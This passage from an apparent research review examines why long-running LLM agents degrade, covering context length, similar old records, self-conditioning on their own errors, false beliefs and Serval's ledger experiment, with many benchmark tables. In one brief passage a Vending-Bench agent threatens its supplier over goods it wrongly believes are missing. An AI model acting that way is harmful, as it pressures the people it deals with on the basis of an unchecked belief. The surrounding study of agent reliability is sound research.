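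| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Average | | 40.6 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 13.7 |

Both models lost accuracy on every task in all four tests. Readable essays did more harm than blank space every time, so the content of the filler matters as well as its length. Masked tokens did about as much harm as blank space, even though the model could read only the evidence and the question. The distance between the evidence and the question must therefore cause some of the loss. Du and colleagues connect this with earlier work that attributes the effect to training, in which models see some distances far more often than others. If that is right, more training on long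 texts should reduce the problem.

Accuracy also fell when the evidence was next to the question, so the distance between them is not the whole cause. A reminder just before the agent acts, like those Wu and colleagues used, shortens the distance but leaves the input long.

Small differences in the table mean little because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K score without filler ranged from 64.2% to 70.6% across tests that should have been identical.

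With 30,000 blank tokens added, the three larger commercial models that Du and colleagues tested mostly did better than smaller models. GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and at most about 3 on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K and lost at most 4 elsewhere. Gemini lost 11 points on HumanEval with 7,500 blank tokens but only about 2 with 30,000, so less filler sometimes did more harm. Claude Sonnet (version 3.5 in the table of results, 3.7 in the text) fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so Claude must often have failed to answer in the required form. Its scores on the sums match its HumanEval scores at every length, probably because of a copying error in the paper.

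### Reciting the evidence first

If length is the problem, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence, then started a new prompt that contained only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added as filler, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score by 5.6 points without the essays, so a small part of the gain comes from reciting or from reading the problem a second time. Most of it appears to come from removing the essays.

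The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o. On a set of questions about several documents, reciting raised its score by 4 points at 32,000 tokens but by only 2 at both 4,000 and 128,000, so reciting doesn't seem to fix the harm from length. Reciting also requires the model to know which facts matter. In Du and colleagues' problems, the evidence is a single block at the start, whereas an agent that runs a shop may need a supplier's message from Monday and a stock count from Thursday.

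### Old orders that look like the current one

Little of an agent's history is blank or as irrelevant to its task as an essay would be. After a few months, the shop's agent may have twenty water orders in its context window, each for 120 bottles but with a different delivery date. Only one of them shows whether more water is on its way.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested near matches of this kind on 18 models. Chroma works on search tools for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause trouble. In one test, a long text contained the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Chroma then added similar statements, such as a college professor's advice to write every day. Adding one such distractor lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the distractors did more damage in longer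 texts. Claude models tended to say they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one with confidence. An agent that behaved like the Claude models would make unnecessary checks, and one that behaved like the GPT models would act on an old order.

Chroma found that the answer's position in the text had no notable effect, so the weakness in the middle of long texts that Du's survey of agent memory described does not appear in every task. Shuffling the sentences of the surrounding text improved results without changing its length, and Chroma could not explain why.

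In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They did much better when given about 300 tokens of relevant text than when given the whole history of about 113,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked how many days had passed between two events, replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. The two conditions differ in more than length, because a model given the full history first has to find the relevant passages.

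Guo and Guo saw a similar confusion in their permission logs. An alarmingly worded withdrawal of one service's permission made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse a different service that had valid permission.

### How much newer models lose

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to Du and colleagues' experiment. They put a long passage of Shakespeare before olympiad maths problems and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and tested five models that reason at length before answering.

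| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, after Shakespeare | Science, alone | Science, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% |

The median loss across the ten comparisons is 3.8 points, compared with an average of about 41 for Llama and Mistral with essays. That is a large improvement, but the two experiments differ in tasks, filler and layout. Llama and Mistral are also much smaller than most of the newer models, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 already lost little in 2025. One of the newer models, gpt-oss-120b, still lost almost 21 points on the science questions.

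All five models also reasoned less when text was added before the problem. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b's average fell from 10,762 tokens of reasoning to 3,711. To see whether the added text made a model check its work less, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write the ending again. With nothing before the problem, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 added tokens, this rose to 46%, and the model used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

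Fewer checks could matter a great deal in an agent. If long input makes an agent less likely to re-examine an order, its small mistakes will last longer, even if it makes no more of them. But shorter reasoning is not always worse. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned about 15% less on the science questions after the Shakespeare text and lost no accuracy.

Losses are larger at much greater lengths. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. It compared each model's average score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens with its average for the full range, in which lengths above 128,000 carry nearly nine-tenths of the weight. The full-range score was 24.3% lower on average, so a model with 60 points on the shorter range would have about 45 on the full one. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%, while the largest drop was 60.5%.

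Some of that loss has causes other than length itself. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model, so some models were missing facts. One of the tasks also gets harder with length, because the model has to search a larger network of connections. The losses differ so much between skills that no single figure describes a model well. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 98 points at learning from examples in its input, while its score for finding specific passages fell from 85 to 50.

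That weakness may already be disappearing in the newest models. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own test of finding passages in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. But finding a passage is only part of the task, as Mistral's copying scores showed.

Most of the business agents described so far read well under 200,000 tokens at a time. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested open-weight models in that range with questions about sets of documents. GLM 4.5 answered about 97% correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents and about 87% with 128,000. The longer sets contain more documents, and therefore more similar facts to confuse, so the test measures the combined effect of length and these distractors. An agent's history grows in much the same way, adding similar facts as it gets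 longer.

*FronTalk (2026)* tests models that build websites over several rounds of feedback, in conversations that can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in early rounds and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well. On a subset of 12 conversations, Claude improved when given a smaller context window, even one of 10,000 tokens. But the smaller window also removed some of Claude's earlier mistakes from its input, as with GPT-4o mini in Vending-Bench, so the shorter length may not be why it improved.

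### Repeated moves in Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. As its context grew "significantly beyond 100k tokens", the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The model accepts more than a million tokens, so a full context window is unlikely to have been the cause.

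Google calls the observation anecdotal, and it did not come from a controlled experiment. A longer history gives an agent more of its own moves to copy, so the repetition may have come from the history's contents rather than its length. Zhang also kept changing the harness during the first run. The agent did not collapse permanently, since it finished the game in 813 hours, and in 406.5 hours on a second run with a fixed harness. Google credits the model's ability to reason over 100,000 tokens with helping it maintain a coherent strategy, so a fairly long history seems to have been useful.

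### Decline while the window fills, then a plateau

The shop's agent from the first section adds 400 tokens per step and has room for 20,000, so its input grows for 50 steps and then truncation keeps it the same length. If length degradation is harming the agent, its error rate should rise during those 50 steps and then level off. The number of similar old orders in view should level off too, because the harness drops roughly one for every new one that arrives.

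Suppose the chance of an error rises evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 0.5% at step 50 and stays there. The agent has about an 86% chance of completing the first 50 steps without an error, but less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000 without one. At a constant 0.1%, its chance of completing 1,000 would be 37%. Length can therefore do serious harm throughout a run, and most of that harm occurs after the input has stopped growing.

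Length cannot explain why an agent breaks down at step 1,000 in particular, because the input was just as long at step 60 and the risk was the same. A constant risk will produce some late failures by chance, but if collapses become more likely long after the window is full, something other than length must have changed. The agent may have lost an old fact, relied on an outdated note, or filled its window with its own mistakes. Irrelevant text can also do harm in a window that never fills. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found that adding blocks of irrelevant text to such a window made a model lose count in all 20 runs.

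The plateau depends on the harness. An agent that adds 400 tokens per step would take 2,500 steps to fill a million-token window, so its performance could decline for the whole run. MerchantBench's simpler harness lets the history grow to 160,000 tokens and then cuts it to 30,000. If length is the main problem, errors should become more common before each cut and rarer after it. If forgetting is the main problem, errors should become more common after the cut, once the agent needs something the harness has removed.

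## The running-sum experiment: do a model's own errors cause more errors?

In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window, but either the longer input or the extra mistakes in it could have been the reason. Sinha and colleagues kept the history the same length and varied only how many of its answers were wrong. Models made more new errors when they saw more old ones, as the self-conditioning explanation predicts. But the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, as most recent agents do, so it explains collapses in older models better than in current ones.

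### Three turns of the task

The model starts with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds that to a running total and replies with only the new total. The three words below come from the paper's sample dictionary, but the error on turn 2 is invented.

| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Model's total | Correct update? |
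|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | No |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | Yes |

On turn 3 the model's total is still wrong, but it has correctly subtracted 64 from its previous total. Sinha and colleagues measure *turn accuracy*, meaning whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so turn 3 counts as a success. *Task accuracy* requires every total so far to be right, so this run fails at turn 2. Carrying an old error forward does not lower turn accuracy, so a drop in turn accuracy means the model is making new errors.

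The task isolates execution, which means carrying out a plan. Each turn names the next word and the dictionary is in the instructions, so the model needs no plan or outside knowledge. Nothing leaves the context window, so all earlier information remains available. If the model gets a running sum wrong, it has misread a number or a total, or added them incorrectly. By contrast, when an agent running a shop orders too little water, it may have planned badly, misjudged demand or lost track of a delivery.

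Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all answering without reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have fallen to 50% only after about 69 turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

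Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two of them, stayed nearly perfect over long runs. When models received each number directly and added it to a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. Keeping track of the total is therefore part of the difficulty, and looking up a number at the same time makes the task harder.

### Histories of equal length

The decline could have come from the growing input or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves. They made a chosen share of the totals wrong, then measured turn accuracy at a fixed later turn, usually turn 100. Each answer was a single number in the same format, so a history full of errors was about as long as a correct one.

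If all of a model's earlier totals are correct but it still does worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, the drop can't come from its own errors and is probably due to the longer input. Input length can't explain why a model does worse after a faulty history than after a correct one of the same length.

Even after an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The paper plots these accuracies without listing their values. Larger models lost less accuracy because of the history's length and more because of its errors. Errors may affect them more because they are better at picking up patterns from their context, including bad ones. Self-conditioning also appeared in the largest models tested, as long as they answered without reasoning.

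The scoring could exaggerate the effect. A model that noticed the errors in its history and replied with the true total would count as wrong, because its answer would not follow from the previous one. This probably didn't happen often, because without reasoning, none of the models could reliably add even two dictionary values in a single turn, let alone 100.

Self-conditioning does not always turn a few errors into a collapse. Suppose a model makes errors at a rate *a* after a clean history, and the rate rises by *b* times the share of errors in its history. In a long run, the share of errors in the history approaches the error rate *e* itself, so

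*e* = *a* + *b* × *e*, which gives *e* = *a* / (1 − *b*)

With *a* at 1% and *b* at 0.5, the error rate settles at 2%. With *b* at 0.9 it settles at 10%, and at 0.99 the model gets every turn wrong. In this simplified calculation, the error rate climbs that high only if each error causes nearly one more. An agent whose accuracy has clearly dropped on turn 100 could just as well be slightly worse but still working.

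### What helped

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer self-conditioned. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have handled each turn independently. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

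Gemma3 models told to think step by step still self-conditioned when their history contained flawed reasoning. They also copied the format of their history, so if earlier turns showed only final answers, the models stopped reasoning despite the instruction. Sinha and colleagues had to leave the old reasoning in the history to keep the models reasoning.

o3-mini, the only reasoning model in Vending-Bench, kept writing its tool calls as ordinary text, perhaps because it was copying the format of its earlier ones. Reasoning may keep a model from repeating wrong sums but not from repeating a wrong format.

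Larger models completed more turns without an error, even though they were more sensitive to their own earlier errors. The gains from increasing model size did not shrink over the range of sizes tested.

Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total on every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used so much text that the models filled their context windows sooner and then failed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

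Majority voting helped only a little. On each turn, Gemma3 12B produced several answers and the most common one became the reply. Voting removes random errors, but every answer comes from a model reading the same history, so if that history biases them all toward the same wrong answer, that answer will still win the vote.

### A window of recent turns

The simplest remedy that worked was to show the model only its latest turns. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer with a smaller window, which suggests that truncation may help agents.

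It works here because old turns contain nothing the model needs. To answer turn 3 in the table, the model needs the total from turn 2 and the value of "doubt". The total includes everything that happened before it, and the dictionary stays in the instructions. A task is called Markovian when its present state contains all the information about the past that matters for the next step.

An agent running a shop has no such running total unless a note or a program keeps one. Without a total, the agent still needs old delivery confirmations, which a short window drops. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy would fail on tasks where any earlier state might matter.

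A smaller window leaves the model less to read and usually fewer mistakes to copy, so, as in Vending-Bench, we can't tell from the improvement whether length or errors caused the harm. Only the injected histories could be used to distinguish the two causes.

Showing the model only the latest ten turns does not lower the share of turns with errors, and raises it if errors become more common during a run. But a small window is more likely to contain no errors. At an error rate of 5%, ten turns are free of errors about 60% of the time, and 100 turns less than 1% of the time. The benefit of a small window could therefore come from shorter input, from fewer errors in view or from frequent chances to continue from a history without errors.

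### Wrong drafts still mislead models that reason

Reasoning removed the effect for sums, but in other tests, errors in the context still affected reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows the results averaged over four sets of competition maths problems.

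| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% | 21.1% |

Qwen3-32B lost about 16 points, even though models in its family ignored wrong totals when they reasoned. The results probably differ because the errors are of different kinds. In the running sum, the wrong answers belong to finished turns, and the model can do the next addition without checking where they came from. A wrong draft concerns the problem the model is still trying to solve. An agent that keeps returning to a supplier who won't reply is closer to this second case.

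The two strongest models lost only two or three points. The four sets contain 60 problems, chosen because good open-weight models solved them only some of the time, so losses this small may be due to chance.

Most models still lost accuracy when Cheng and colleagues told them that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle where the structure of two solutions can be compared exactly, new answers were closer to the wrong draft than answers written without it. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own latest answer, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas taking a majority vote among independent answers steadily improved accuracy. The decline is evidence of a feedback loop in a reasoning model, although gpt-oss-20b is small and reacts unusually strongly to wrong drafts.

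A model that can normally solve a problem may still fail it when its earlier turns contain wrong answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without two wrong answers in their own earlier turns. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.13, so its normal accuracy on a problem was a poor predictor of its accuracy after those errors. The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

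### Repeated failures in agents with tools

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agents. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents with unreliable tools. In 48.6% of failed runs, the agent kept using its tools heavily after an error without recovering.

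Such counts show that agents often repeat themselves after an error, but not that the error caused the repetition. An agent that can't find a product may search for it ten times because it has no better idea, and would have done so even if its history contained no errors. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should restore the agent to the same state, change only the suspected part of its history and let it continue. Injecting the totals is a simple version of this test.

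*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) runs a similar test on small models that call tools. It compares what an agent would write next before and after a failed call enters its history. The agent's most likely output never matched the failed call beforehand, but was an exact copy of it in 19% of cases afterwards. Seeing the failure made the agent more likely to repeat it, which is a narrow form of self-conditioning. Deleting the failure from the history can also lead to a repeat. If the agent chose the call itself, deletion restores the context that led to that choice, and a deterministic agent will make the same call again.

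Errors may also spread from one choice of tool to the next. Lee (2026), cited in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), found that one tool call that departs from the expected route makes the next call more likely to depart from it too. A single bad plan could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence that errors cause more errors.

An error that the agent has corrected may help it later. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error later recovered from 76.0% of errors of the same type and 47.5% of errors of other types. Some types of error are easier to fix, which may explain part of the gap, and agents that recover once are probably more capable. But the running-sum histories contained only uncorrected errors. A history that shows both a mistake and its repair may have a different effect, and agents in a business often see the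 results of their mistakes.

### From wrong totals to false beliefs

The false beliefs in Vending-Bench were a different kind of error. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku run, the agent threatened its supplier over goods it thought were missing, and each email followed sensibly enough from that belief, at least at first. Such steps would count as correct updates of a wrong total under turn accuracy. The agent was carrying one error forward, and it could do that for months without becoming more likely to make new ones. Serval found a corrupted counter that persisted in the same way in the ledger experiment, which the next section covers.

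An experimenter must control both an agent's history and the world it acts on to show that a false belief harms the agent. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They point out that earlier evidence for self-conditioning came from injected histories without any environment. A model with a wrong running total has no environment, such as a stock room, to check it against.

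The first test used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up values with tools. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history, and let a model continue from the same point. The score was the share of the next few unfinished squares that were correct at the end.

| What the history contained | Squares correct |
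|---|---|
| The original error | 50.1% |
| The error and a neutral note | 50.6% |
| The error and a note identifying it, with the right value | 65.8% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The agent did worst with the false record, which hid its error and showed the right value, so seeing its own error was probably not the main problem. The wrong value was still in the grid, and the history now gave the agent no reason to correct it. The truthful note left the error in view and helped, although most of its benefit came from supplying the answer for that one square.

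The result does not rule out self-conditioning in agents. Each edit concerned a single error and left the rest of the history unchanged, whereas the running-sum histories could contain dozens of errors. The false record also did more damage to other squares than to the one it described, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why. Most runs used all 24 permitted steps, so the step limit may have stopped some agents before they finished.

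A second test, in a set of simulated apps called AppWorld, resembles the shop's problem with orders. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed some data. They then independently varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. When the change was missing, a false report of success reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was present, a false report of failure reduced it from 49% to 38%.

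In AppWorld tasks where the step had added an entry to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the entry again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The failure message stated that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the duplicates more than a vaguer message would have. Even so, one wrong line in the history can lead a recent model to repeat an action it has already completed.

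A false belief reinforces itself only if the agent's later steps keep it from being corrected, for example if the agent stops checking it or writes notes that later seem to confirm it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a tendency that could help false beliefs persist. Models rarely said that a wrong claim was wrong when it appeared in their own earlier reasoning, but did so much more often when the same words appeared to come from a user or a tool. However, they often still reached the right answer silently, so the difference in how often they openly rejected the claim overstates the difference in how often they believed it. The same tendency might also partly explain why the truthful note in AgentCE-Bench helped, since it was presented as a user's message.

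The AppWorld runs suggest that many false beliefs don't last. When the history wrongly reported success, the two models made the missing request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change had really been made. So in about half of the runs with a false report, something other than the report led the model to repeat the step. In AgentCE-Bench the agents received less warning. Of 1,074 unedited runs that an agent declared finished, 393 still contained a wrong value. A tool had confirmed only that it stored the value, and the agents apparently took this to mean that the value was right.

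## The ledger experiment: which component fails first?

A single success rate can't show which of an agent's abilities failed first. Serval gave Qwen3-8B a bookkeeping task of 400 easy steps, had it answer without reasoning, and scored three parts of the task separately. The model got worse at recognising old records as the run went on, but it kept a running counter without error. When a block of irrelevant text was added before each record, the model got the counter wrong in every run. The full history was in the context window during both failures, so forgetting caused neither of them.

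### One line per record

The model receives the rules of a ledger once, at the start. Each later message contains one record: a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model answers with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code appeared earlier in the run, the model must instead give the count and then report a duplicate.

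Suppose record 212 has the code k7qd and the numbers 14 and 23. The correct answer is 212, K7QD, 37 and the string. If record 62 had the same code, the correct answer is 212 and a report of a duplicate. The model can get the sum from the current message alone, and the count by adding one to the count in its previous answer. To recognise a duplicate, it has to match the code with a record from 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps earlier.

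Serval scores each part separately, so a line with a wrong count can still have a correct sum. The model's own answers, including its mistakes, stay in its history. The string tests whether the model is still reading its input, and Serval would have excluded any run in which the model often failed to copy it. All 212 runs in the original experiments passed. The longest input was 24,401 tokens in a window of 40,960, so the harness never had to drop any input.

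### Missed repeats and false alarms

Over 20 runs, a run that had not yet made a recognition error had a 0.19% chance per step of making one before step 200 and a 1.1% chance after it. Seven runs made their first recognition error in the first half, and 12 of the other 13 made theirs in the second. At the earlier rate, only about four of those 13 would have made one. The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps. The error rate for the current record's code or sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a moderate rise. A second machine gave almost the same results.

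A baseline with a constant error rate can't produce this rise, but the task also got harder, because repeats from 150 or more steps back occurred only in the second half. The table breaks down the recognition errors by record type.

| Record | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat from 5 or 40 steps back | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Repeat from 150 steps back | no such records | 20 of 80 |
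| Repeat from 300 steps back | no such records | 8 of 80 |
| New code | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

The model missed recent repeats no more often late in the run than early. In most of its other late errors, it reported a new code as a duplicate.

The model missed 25% of repeats from 150 steps back but only 10% from 300 steps back, so distance alone doesn't explain the misses. A record 300 steps back must be among the first 100, near the start of the input, where recall is often better than in the middle. With only 80 repeats of each kind, chance may also have contributed to the difference.

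False alarms are harder to describe as forgetting, since the model "recognised" something it had never seen. Serval considers them compatible with interference, in which similar stored items make each other harder to recall correctly. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found a related effect when they repeatedly changed the values of up to 46 labels and asked models for the latest ones. The more old values a label had, the more often models answered with an old value, even when the input length stayed the same.

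In the ledger, though, the average late step had only about three times as many earlier codes as the average early one, while false alarms became roughly forty times as common. That second ratio is imprecise because there was only one early false alarm. Real duplicates also rose, from six per run in the first half to 13 in the second. The model therefore had more of its own duplicate reports in view, which may have made it more likely to report another.

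The design can't separate these influences because, at step 300, the run has lasted longer, the input is longer and the model has seen more codes than at step 100. An experimenter could pad the input at step 100 with neutral text to match the length at step 300 without adding codes. A small test in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) gives weak evidence that the items matter more than the length. Over 80 decisions, about 1,200 tokens of neutral padding lowered accuracy only from 100% to 96.25%. With an earlier version of the padding that introduced the name of a new item, accuracy was 75–80%. But the new name also changed the cues for telling items apart, so this isn't a clean comparison.

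Self-conditioning doesn't seem necessary to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, recognition errors still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. That is only eight errors, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data.

### Text that broke the counter

Serval then repeated the runs with extra text before each record. This text appeared only in the current message and was not kept in the history. One version repeated the rules, another listed the codes seen so far, and a third contained irrelevant prose and invented codes. The figures below come from the second machine. Recognition errors count only up to the first one in each run.

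| Text before each record | Runs that lost count | Recognition errors per step | Errors on the current record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.0039 | 0.77% |
| The rules | 6 of 8 | 0.14 | 0.69% |
| Codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.0019 | 0.57% |
| Irrelevant prose and codes | 20 of 20 | 0.0048 | 0.58% |

With the irrelevant text, about 63% of all lines had a wrong count, yet the model still processed more than 99% of current records correctly. It kept working normally with one false number, so this was not a coherence collapse. Some Vending-Bench agents similarly acted sensibly at first on a false belief about a delivery.

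Total length can't be the reason. At step 100, the irrelevant text increased the input from about 5,900 tokens to 6,700. Runs without it passed 6,700 tokens soon afterwards and kept counting correctly for more than 250 further steps. The text's position is a more likely explanation, because the text came between the model's last answer and its next one. Serval suggests that the text may disrupt the layout of the prompt, which otherwise lets the model continue a simple pattern. The added distance from the last count may also matter, as it did with the masked filler in Du and colleagues' tests.

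The list of seen codes cut total recognition errors by roughly three-quarters, presumably because the model no longer had to search its whole history. But it also broke the counter sooner than the irrelevant text did, at a median of step 18 instead of step 114. Serval first attributed this to the content of the list, but withdrew that explanation after a follow-up in which the real list and a list in the same format, with codes that never occurred in the ledger, each broke the counter in 19 of 20 runs. A memory system that inserts retrieved notes before each step might cause similar damage, and a test that scored only recognition would miss it.

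Serval first gave each line a single label and ranked counter errors above wrong sums, so once a run lost count, its wrong sums were not counted. Under this scoring, the list of seen codes seemed to make the model better at processing current records. After an external review, Serval rescored every line and the improvement vanished, with the measured error rate under the list rising from 0.00076 to 0.0052 per step. The recognition results did not change. Any study that assigns each failed run a single cause can hide other failures in the same way.

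Oddly, all eight runs in which the rules were repeated made a recognition error within 25 steps, while none of the runs without added text did. Serval did not test why, and eight runs is a small sample. In Zhu and Yuan's conversations, by contrast, repeating a rule after a failure often restored compliance.

### A count ten too high

To see what the counter depends on, Serval let each run reach about step 100 and then changed the count in the model's latest answer to ten more than the true value. If the true count was 101, the history now showed 111. The correct next count was 102, but a model that relied on the altered line would write 112. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The mistake was visible in the history, because the line before the altered one still showed 100.

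In a second set of runs, an exact reminder ("last valid counter = N") came before every later message. All 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps. The task had asked the model to carry its count forward, and when it had no reminder, it did so without checking. This is one old error carried forward, like a wrong running total, not self-conditioning. Similar errors may be common in conversations. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), GPT-4o classified wrong final answers by cause and traced 70% to 90% of them to the tested model's earlier responses.

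The next test combined the reminder with the disruption. Irrelevant text came before every record for 200 steps. Serval compared four conditions on the same 20 sequences of records.

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| One exact reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
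| An exact reminder before every record | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The neutral text did not help, so the reminder's benefit did not come from its extra length. The reminder's wording may have contributed as well as the number. The repeated reminder had no clear effect on errors in sums, but the data do not rule out up to 1.6 times as many.

A single reminder did not reliably correct the count. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the true count, one returned to it only briefly, and four recovered but later lost count again. Four stayed correct to the end, and one had too few steps left to judge. The wrong count was only one line old when the reminder arrived, yet in the five runs that never recovered, the model continued from its own number.

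### When a correct reminder is not enough

An agent that has just read the exact count only needs to add one, but most reminders leave more to work out. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) had agents carry out the steps of a procurement project on request and showed them an always-correct checklist at every turn. In ten-step projects, the checklist raised the share of faultless runs only from 38% to 55% for Qwen3-235B without reasoning. One of the most common mistakes was repeating a finished step, in one case just after the agent noted that the checklist marked it as done.

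The model did better when a program worked out what the state meant for the current request, for example that the step was already done and needed no action. The share of faultless runs rose to 84%, and to 98% when the program also blocked actions that contradicted the state. With reasoning switched on, the model scored 80% with or without the checklist, but in larger projects with more dependencies, the checklist raised its score from 63% to 88%.

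An exact reminder also needs a reliable source. Serval's harness had the true count because it had sent the records itself. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the state behind their blocking program, an average of about 0.8 corruptions per run lowered the share of faultless runs from 98% to 72%.

Other tests with exact state also found only a partial repair. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), supplying the exact final state after a multi-turn conversation raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.549. The score was 0.778 with a clean, single-turn request, so supplying the state recovered less than half of the loss. The old dialogue was still in the input and may have continued to mislead the model.

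The value of a reminder also depends on the task. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters the exact state in three simple games. Having the state helped more than a shortened history or hints about the next step when the agent had to search a tree and keep track of unexplored branches. It had little effect when the agent had to find a way across a grid. Deleting the history once the state was available helped the two smaller models but hurt the two larger ones.

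### Larger models and a longer calculation

Serval's main results come from one small model, one task and a single author. Larger Qwen3 models recognised duplicates much better. After step 173, the hazard was 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0016 at 14 billion and about 0.0005 at 32 billion. Counter failures did not fall steadily with size. Without any added text, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs of the 4-billion model, in none at 8 or 14 billion, and in two at 32 billion. All of these models answered without reasoning, and allowing it might change the results. Of the 15 comparisons in the original study that initially looked significant, only seven survived the strictest correction for multiple testing, though the late rise in recognition errors survived it on both machines.

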